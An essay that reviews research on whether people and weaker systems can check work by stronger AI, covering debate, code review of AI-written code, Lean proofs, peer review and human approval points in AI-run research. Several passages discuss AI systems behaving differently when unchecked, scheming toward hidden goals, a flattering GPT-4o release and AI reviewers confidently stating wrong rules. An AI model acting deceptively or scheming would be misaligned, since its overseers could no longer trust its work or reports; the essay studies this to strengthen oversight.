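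All this work treats human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, those answers define what counts as correct. Debate can reduce a question about a whole code change to one about a version number, which most people can be trusted to answer. But if the last question is whether a paper's statistical method suits its data, and the judge is wrong about that, the wrong side wins even though the theorems still hold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough of what the systems could do.

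### Faults that are hard to point to

Some faults leave nothing in the work for an auditor to point to. Li and colleagues mention an AI agent that calculates hundreds of statistics about different groups of people and then writes up the most surprising one. Every number in the paper may be right, but the fault is that it leaves out hundreds of other results, which an auditor who samples its sentences will never see. A log of the agent's calculations would reveal the omission, if the auditor has it and thinks to count them. An omission is generally easy to demonstrate once someone knows what is missing, such as a court ruling that a legal memo should have cited, but finding it requires knowledge of the field as well as the memo.

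The specification may also be wrong. Program A correctly counts the days between two dates, but if a lease charges for both the first and the last day, the program's count will always be one day short. Tests against the auditor's calendar would not reveal the error, because both counts would leave out the same day. Someone would have to read the lease to find it. Noticing that a standard of success is incomplete may take more understanding than meeting it.

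Matters of judgement, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe, are harder still. The developers can agree with an auditor about every test and result and still think the evidence is good enough when the auditor does not. Breaking the dispute into smaller questions helps with those that have definite answers, such as whether the model mentioned that it was being tested, but it may not settle how much the answers matter.

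Claims that something never happens have a similar weakness. One wrong result proves that a date program is faulty, but no list of correct test results proves that it is right for all dates. A mathematical proof can show that a ten-line program is right for every date, but nobody has yet written down exactly what a proof would have to show for a statement such as "this system will not deceive its users".

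### Judging the expert instead of the work

People who cannot judge a piece of work can sometimes judge whoever produced it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people assess their expertise (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

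A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments can still see that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. This is weak evidence that the first expert is right, since a quick and confident debater can be wrong. The judge of an AI debate is in roughly the same position if the debate ends on a question the judge cannot answer.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they think for themselves. Goldman argued that if a hundred followers would repeat whatever their teacher believed, their support adds nothing to the teacher's. A hundred copies of one AI model are an even clearer case. Two different models may also share mistakes and biases if developers trained both on similar data and rewarded both for pleasing similar raters.

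Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can judge some of them without the knowledge this seems to require, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, a novice who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still check the sky on the predicted day. An astronomer who is right every time must know something that the novice does not.

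This test suits AI systems better than people in one way, because an auditor can ask the same system thousands of questions with known answers. If the system answers 200 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1.5%. But a good record on programs that tests can check is only indirect evidence about research plans that nobody can check, especially if training rewarded real success on the programs and the appearance of success on the plans. A system that can tell when someone will check its answer could also behave differently when nobody will.

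### Is checking easier than producing?

Most plans for supervising stronger systems assume that checking work is easier than producing it. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike applies this idea to alignment research. He expects people to get a more capable AI researcher by evaluating its work than by writing examples for it to imitate. AI assistants could help with the evaluation, and they would be easier to supervise than the AI researcher because finding flaws is easier than doing the research.

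Leike acknowledges that alignment research usually has no gold labels. His test of a simpler case was inconclusive. People judged programs slightly more accurately on average when an AI critic pointed out possible bugs, but the difference was small enough that it could be noise.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the general principle in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). The examples people usually give to support it, such as factorisation, come from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but impossible in general to decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

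The counterexample is correct, but an auditor can choose to accept only programs that obviously stop, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. The debate protocols similarly make Alice lose if her argument is true but delicate. The auditor loses little by this restriction if a system can put most useful work into a checkable form, but loses a great deal if the best work resembles an experienced doctor's hunch, which may be right even though the doctor cannot fully explain it.

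Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no output of an AI system would be both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before they use it. In his view, a much more capable system evaluates options that people would never think of, and people cannot foresee all the consequences of its proposals, so they would not notice some faults until it was too late.

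Leike's goal is more modest than the one Yudkowsky rules out. He wants people to supervise a system only slightly more capable than they are, then rely on its research to align the next one. Whether this works depends on how reliable that research has to be and whether people can tell when it falls short. A subtle mistake in it could carry over into every later system.

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, and gustaf (2026) published the debate as *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, does not claim that checking is always easier. His theorems set out conditions under which a weaker judge can rely on a debate, and experiments must test whether real research meets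 those conditions. By Irving's own account, the experiments since Barnes's have mostly been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so it is not very reassuring that such arguments have not appeared.

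## How well is code reviewed when the reviewer could not have written it?

Yudkowsky and Irving disagree about how far people can check work they could not have produced. Code review offers some of the most direct evidence, because reviewers can run the program and users eventually report many of its faults. Normally, a developer proposes a change to a shared program, and a colleague reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. AI models now write much of the code and do a growing share of the reviewing.

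### What a reviewer can use besides reading

A type checker confirms that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects. It would reject a date program that tried to subtract a name from a date, but it would pass Program B, whose only fault is a wrong rule about leap years. Tests compare a program's results with known answers, so they reveal faults in cases that somebody thought of. Running the program on new inputs reveals crashes, and it reveals wrong results if the reviewer has a trusted calendar or another source of right answers.

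A specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, can show that otherwise sound code does the wrong thing, such as charging for both the first and last day of a lease. A reviewer can also learn from the change history that an odd-looking line was added to fix an old bug, and that deleting it would bring the bug back.

Tests can be weaker than they look. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but reveal fewer faults than tests by people. Even tests that people have screened let faults through. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, stronger tests reject 18.6% of the AI-written repairs that pass the official ones, by the count of Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

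Automatic checks also leave many defects for the reviewer to find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that 47 of 65 defects planted in AI-written scientific code reached review.

### People reviewing AI-written code

The clearest controlled evidence on human reviewers comes from a small task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether AI-written assertions for short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result is right. Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions instead of a whole program.

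The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, accepting the other 51%. If 10% of all assertions were wrong, about 7% of those approved by one of these programmers would still be wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion about it rejected the right answer whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error. Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out one of an assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

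Ten more programmers did the task while thinking aloud. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through a counterexample. Counterexamples are easy to check, but the programmers seldom looked for one until they already suspected a mistake.

Most of the participants could probably have written these functions themselves. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, instead tested marketing and sales professionals with no programming experience, who read plain-language accounts of eight data analyses that an AI model had coded. A note warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus. They caught none of the serious flaws consistently and missed some entirely.

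Participants could spot some of the flaws without technical knowledge. The model was asked how sales would respond to prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of ten participants noticed. In a second survey, where the account set out each step separately, eight of nine noticed. But participants were better at noticing mistakes in what the model wrote than things it left out. Most missed that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the holidays, although they worked in marketing and sales. The samples were tiny and the model is now old.

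*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) examines what influences reviewers but does not measure how many faults they find. The researchers had 125 people, mostly master's students, choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four security holes, much as raters compare outputs in RLHF. Besides correctness, participants favoured repairs that made the fix clear and looked easy to install. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human repair even though the code had not changed.

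*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners. An "AI-generated" label made them look at code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but they did not scan it any more closely. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them.

A more direct test would give developers real changes made by AI agents and count the faults they catch. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which developers would review changes with and without the agent's instructions and session log, but it had not yet been run as of October.

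### AI models as reviewers

Chenyang Yang, Hao He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had confirmed, for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* Claude Opus 5 named the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of the changes, compared with 47.7% for a model about five months older. Half of the bugs had got past the human reviewers, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those.

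That is impressive, but the collection contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and the score does not count false alarms. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two big proprietary projects, where fewer bugs were visible in those lines. The reviewers also rarely ran code, although they could. Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its steps.

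How well review works depends largely on where the faults come from. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), researchers planted faults in programs, and AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the faulty versions. Their *false-alarm rate*, the share of faultless items they flagged, was 14% to 16%. In the astrophysics code, the most sensitive AI reviewer stopped 46 of the 47 defects that reached it. It also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, though most of its objections named real weaknesses.

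Shen and colleagues instead used faults that tests had already missed. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All the repairs had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the whole project and write new tests. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong repairs at every effort setting. The best result came from Opus 5.5 at high effort, which rejected only 2 of the 35 correct repairs. If one in six incoming repairs is wrong, about 9% of the repairs it accepts will still be wrong.

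The wrong-acceptance rate was 1% in one experiment and 45% in the other partly because, in the second, the Django tests had already removed the repairs that failed in obvious ways, and reviewers judged only the rest. The 45% may also overstate how often reviewers were wrong. An AI judge found that the original request clearly called for the disputed behaviour in only 6 of the 55 cases, and did not call for it in 32. If a request does not say what should happen, a reviewer who accepts the repair may not have made a mistake.

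Zietsman (2026) tested how much code review depends on knowledge that is not in the code, in three small experiments with five planted bugs each. The first set were textbook mistakes, including a missing century rule for leap years, and Claude caught all of them in every run. It would probably have caught the bug in Program B too. The second set broke the conventions of particular trades. Claude always caught a flat tax rate where the law has brackets, but it missed the wrong method of estimating interest rates between known points all five times, each time raising a different concern and approving the calculation.

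In the third experiment, four AI products reviewed five more bugs of this kind. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each product caught the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digits for ships | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
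| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft, and in every run Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule. A second reviewer from another company would have helped with this bug, but not with the diagnosis codes.

Executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run, caught every bug in all three experiments. But Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing the specifications, and acknowledges that this was an unfair advantage. Someone who did not know the rule about diagnosis codes could not have written the specification that caught the bug. A person who knows the rule can write it into a specification once, and every later reviewer can use it.

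Models sometimes miss a flaw when writing code but recognise it when asked to review that code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable to attack, and recognised the problem in 70. This fits Leike's expectation that finding flaws is easier than avoiding them, at least for well-known kinds of flaw.

### Instructions that no test can check

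Many software projects now contain instruction files, which tell AI coding agents in plain language how to work on the project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Wenhao Yang, Runzhi He and Minghui Zhou (2026) gathered 1,912 concerns that people had raised while reviewing changes to such files. Three AI reviewers examined the same changes with access to the whole project. Each found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they found 6.9%. In a comparable evaluation on ordinary code, individual tools found 20% to 32%.

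Wenhao Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of an automatic way to determine whether an instruction is true, necessary or up to date. The reviewers did worst at judging whether a rule belonged in the file at all, and the best of them recovered 2.2% of those concerns.

This can only be part of the explanation, because the reviewers also missed faults that can be checked directly. The best reviewer raised 9 of 134 concerns about commands, links and file paths that would not work. None raised any of the 38 concerns about things the file had made up, such as a folder that did not exist, although anyone could have confirmed these by looking. Some of the low scores therefore reflect reviewers that hardly looked. One praised a file's folder structure although the file referred to a missing folder, and another dismissed about a third of the changes in a single sentence.

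Recovering someone else's comments is also a hard test. The researchers did not measure how many of the concerns a second person would have raised, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. Still, the missed concerns were not trivial, since authors acted on 71% of the concerns all three reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those the reviewers caught.

When no concrete example can demonstrate a fault, a reviewer has to persuade the author that it exists. For instance, a maintainer may object to a correct, well-written rule because it does not suit the project's purpose, which may not be written down anywhere. An AI system that programs better than the maintainer can still lack this knowledge, so the maintainer is the better judge of whether the rule suits the project. An outside auditor would not necessarily share this insider's advantage.

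### More code than anyone reads

A reviewer who can understand every change may still not have time to read them all. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 survey respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Nearly all respondents had at some point accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported this less often.

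*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the amount of code regular contributors submitted to open-source AI projects rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 rate on changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use.

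Almost three times as much code, with somewhat less than half as many comments per line, gives roughly the same total number of comments as before, or slightly more. We would expect this if reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes. Comments per line could also fall for harmless reasons, for example if AI-written code is wordier or automatic reviewers now handle the small points.

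Other data point the opposite way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of AI agents' accepted changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the usual rate for human-written changes. But often the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

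Some staff at AI laboratories say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. These are remarks and a forecast, and neither company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code.

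Hiring more reviewers would relieve a shortage of time, but it would do little about faults that none of them can recognise.

### Asking developers to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI laboratories submit to *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, then call its developers to a meeting at short notice. The developers must explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one of them must understand each important part. If the developers can't show this understanding, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until they can.

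The auditors would examine only a sample. If developers could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they could not explain. If the share were 5%, 90 audits would be needed for the same chance.

Suppose the audit covers Program B from the leap-year example. A developer who never read the program will fail the audit, while one who did will say that it treats every fourth year as a leap year. An auditor who knows the leap-year rules will recognise the fault, but one who doesn't will hear a clear and accurate explanation and pass the developer. A developer who cannot explain Program A will fail even though that program is correct.

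The audit thus directly measures what developers don't understand, and it finds a fault only if their explanation reveals it to an auditor who recognises it. It should work best against the volume problem, because people can't explain code they haven't read. It would do little about a misconception that developers and auditors share. Auditors would also have to probe fluent answers, because participants in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had not made.

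The proposal does not require developers to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. A team could therefore pass even if its model had a serious fault that nobody understood. No laboratory has tried the procedure, so it is unknown how consistently auditors would grade.

### Do reviewers lose the skill?

Reviewers who rely on AI may gradually become worse at reviewing. The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026, cited in Bodkin et al.). Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without working much faster on average. In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student who was short of time described checking one model's answers by asking a second model, which kept giving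 answers similar to the first's.

The evidence on the other side is weaker. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programmers who used AI more were worse at judging assertions. But experience did not predict accuracy either, so the task may not have measured a skill that people gain or lose at work. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure skill, but studied practitioners' opinions in thousands of blog posts and forum threads. They concluded that AI can strengthen or weaken review, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work.

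Shen and Tamkin showed that people learn less when AI helps them, which is a concern for new developers. This does not mean that an engineer with twenty years' experience will forget how to find bugs. To test that, researchers would have to give the same reviewers code with planted faults year after year, and compare those who rely heavily on AI with those who do not.

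## How are proofs and technical analyses checked by people who could not have produced them?

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, while tests cannot check an ordinary program this completely. The proof must be written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. This is the best case for a weaker auditor, who still has to trust the kernel and work out exactly what the proof establishes.

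Checking that a statement written in Lean matches the intended theorem can be tricky. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the code lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although no proof of it could pass.

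That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code had covered only positive whole numbers smaller than 1, the statement would be trivially true, because there are none. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and someone who read only the theorem's name would think Fermat's problem had a new solution.

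### How much there is to read

How much people have to read depends on the statement, however long the proof is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician and Claude produced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). But the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, because Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully, already defines the function it concerns. The Hodge conjecture uses objects that the library does not yet define, so one attempt to state it takes over 10,000 extra lines.

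The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

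This inference is reasonable, since a definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that wrongly included extra groups would make the theorem weaker, and the proof would still pass.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code is about a different theorem from the paper's main one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The code is still useful, because a sign error has since invalidated three of the papers that had none.

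Running the check can also take more computing power than the checker has. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let an invalid proof through.

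### The Yang–Mills committee

In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought a committee of five physicists and mathematicians an AI-written proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements, described the committee's work on 3 November. The members were checking whether the definitions and the theorem's statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the informal proof agreed with the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They relied on the computer to check that the steps were valid.

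By 25 November the committee had finished reviewing OpenAI's first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. In the leap-year example, a proof that a program always returns a whole number of days would be similarly weak, since Program B does that too. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

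The kernel could not have found this gap, because a valid proof of a weak theorem is still valid. Finding it took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. The computer did the checking that grows with the length of the proof, but the committee still needed a great deal of expertise to judge the theorem's statement.

The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Lean does not check for credit, and a proof can be valid without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records the same two complaints about OpenAI's September proof concerning the equations of fluid flow with an external force. Critics disputed both its credit and whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

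Some people objected to the committee keeping the Yang–Mills material private while examining it. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a proof and an account of what it establishes can appear together. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and they released all their remaining material, marked as unassessed.

### Proofs that people still have to read

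Experts check most proofs by reading them rather than with Lean. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting solutions, with at least two referees per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

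The referees repeatedly noticed that solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A non-expert who read a few pages at random would mostly see careful, correct work. An auditor has to go straight to the hardest steps, and identifying them takes some knowledge of the field.

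The referees also found that several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two, but someone first has to know that the earlier paper exists.

Checking the solutions took a lot of skilled labour. They were at most twelve pages each, yet the organisers brought the referees together at Harvard for two days and needed at least 78 reports. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings. The conditions were also relatively favourable, because each problem already had a human proof of eight pages or less. Referees checking an AI proof of an open problem would have no human proof to compare it with.

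### Asking authors to explain their papers

Conferences have to check far more papers with far less time for each. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them.

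STOC now limits authors to five submissions each and requires a 20- to 30-minute video for every paper, in which at least one author explains the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows AI help with the slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible in the recording. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

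This resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed for AI laboratories, but it is easier to pass because authors can rehearse with an AI model until they are fluent, and nobody interrupts them with questions. Reviewers also do not have to watch the videos. Having one member of the 99-person committee watch each video would take about 700 hours in total, or seven hours per member.

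As with those audits, a good explanation is only indirect evidence that the work is right. STOC also has the rule because researchers come to the conference to learn about each other's work, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is of little use to them. STOC describes all the new policies as experiments.

### Scientists judging reviews

No proof checker can verify an empirical claim. A study of whether an insurance scheme made people healthier can have correct arithmetic and still be wrong because it compared the wrong groups. The usual safeguard is peer review, but reviewers often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had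 accepted a random quarter of the papers, that share would have been 75%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Kim and colleagues looked at individual criticisms rather than verdicts. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original human reviews, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists with expertise in the papers' subfields rated 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence for it was sufficient. This took 469 hours, or a little under ten minutes per criticism.

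GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines the three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The design of the comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average, and a reviewer who raises only the strongest points will usually have a better average rating. The AI reviewers also had to attach quotations as evidence, which the scientists were rating.

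One AI criticism of a paper shows how much an auditor can check without a gold label. The AI reviewer examined the source code for the paper's method of simulating molecules. It pointed out that one calculation would break down if two stored molecular shapes were nearly identical, and reported that the code failed when given such a case. This is a witness, since anyone with the code can repeat the test. The test did not show whether the problem affected the simulations in the paper, and the reviewer could only ask the authors for more information. A scientist rating the criticism still had to decide how much it mattered.

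Adding more AI reviewers would probably help less than adding more people. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The models also shared weaknesses. For example, they understood a subfield's standard methods poorly and tended to lose track of material across long papers and their supplements. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The models are about a year old, so the scores have probably changed, but the overlap would be a problem for any panel of similar models.

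### Putting people at the decisions

People can approve the main decisions while research is under way instead of reviewing the finished paper. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on AI-written social science. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed four large datasets. In 100 runs, the agents did everything from choosing the question to writing the paper. In another 100, fixed code processed the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

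The person gave the first two approvals before seeing the final estimates, so the question and method were settled before the results came in. This guards against an agent calculating hundreds of statistics and writing up the most surprising one. Three experts then graded the runs without being told which arrangement had produced them. They found critical failures in 72% of the runs without a person and 16% of the runs with one.

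A further 80 runs separated the effects of the two changes. The table gives the share of runs with a critical failure.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code handles the data | 45% | 70% |

Both changes seem to help, although each figure comes from only 20 runs.

The drop from 72% to 16% overstates how much the research itself improved, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the person refused to approve the paper. That makes sense for a system meant to stop bad papers, but it hides how many the agents produced. In the runs with people, the experts judged the causal method not credible in 35 of 100 cases, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with a method that was not credible were therefore not counted as failures. If the person refused to approve all 19 of those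 papers, 16 of the other 81, about one in five, still had a critical failure. Without people, the method was not credible in 69 of 100 runs, so involving people cut the rate of methods judged not credible by about half.

The blinding was also incomplete. Only the arrangement with people could produce a run that ended with a person's refusal, so the experts could tell where such a run came from.

Two of the cases show what evidence the people at the approval points had. In the first, the agents tried to test whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural people who joined with people in cities. The comparison is valid only if inflammation had been following parallel trends in the two groups before the scheme began, and a standard test showed that it had not. The AI reviewers saw this result but played it down and suggested fixes. The person refused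 to approve the paper. Again, the person had evidence to rely on, in this case the failed test, and mainly had to take it seriously.

In the second case, the agents found that older people spent more on outpatient care after joining an insurance plan for urban employees. But people tended to join the plan around retirement, and many retire because of failing health, which would also increase their spending. Even with a sophisticated statistical method, the agents could not separate the two explanations using the data they had. A reviewer had to know enough about retirement to notice this problem. After several rounds of criticism, the paper claimed only an association.

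The experts who graded the runs were economists and quantitative social scientists, so they could have done this kind of analysis themselves. The experiment is good evidence that attention at the right points prevents mistakes, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the people approving the method could not follow it.

### AI-written research on AI safety

Bowkis and colleagues worry about that situation in AI safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next one. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

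Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI may also make mistakes that people do not expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer who would never make this mistake may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read closely, and later work may use concepts that people cannot follow.

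In most sciences, evidence eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers cannot rely on this, because the decisive experiment would be to release a dangerous system and see what it does.

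The evidence for these reasons is uneven. It is strongest for training pressure, which Wen and colleagues observed, although with small models and crude rewards. It is weaker for unfamiliar mistakes. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study identified 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, so an expert can notice a mistake that is peculiar to AI. Any referee of human papers would recognise the kind of gaps found in the First Proof solutions. This part of the argument is hard to test, because mistakes that nobody noticed would not appear in either study.

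The claim about feedback also seems too strong for the near future. Developers release imperfect systems and learn from them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. Their argument applies most clearly to a later system that could do serious damage before anyone withdrew it. It depends heavily on how much warning weaker systems would give, which is uncertain.

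### Ten sound studies and a wrong conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose that, before any research, there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten studies look for signs of scheming. An agent that is not scheming always passes each study, while a scheming agent passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

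Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how agents behave. The theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every study. The same ten clean results then leave the probability of scheming at about 17%, and another hundred studies based on the same theory would barely reduce it. It is a mistake to treat these results as separate pieces of evidence, even though each study reported them accurately.

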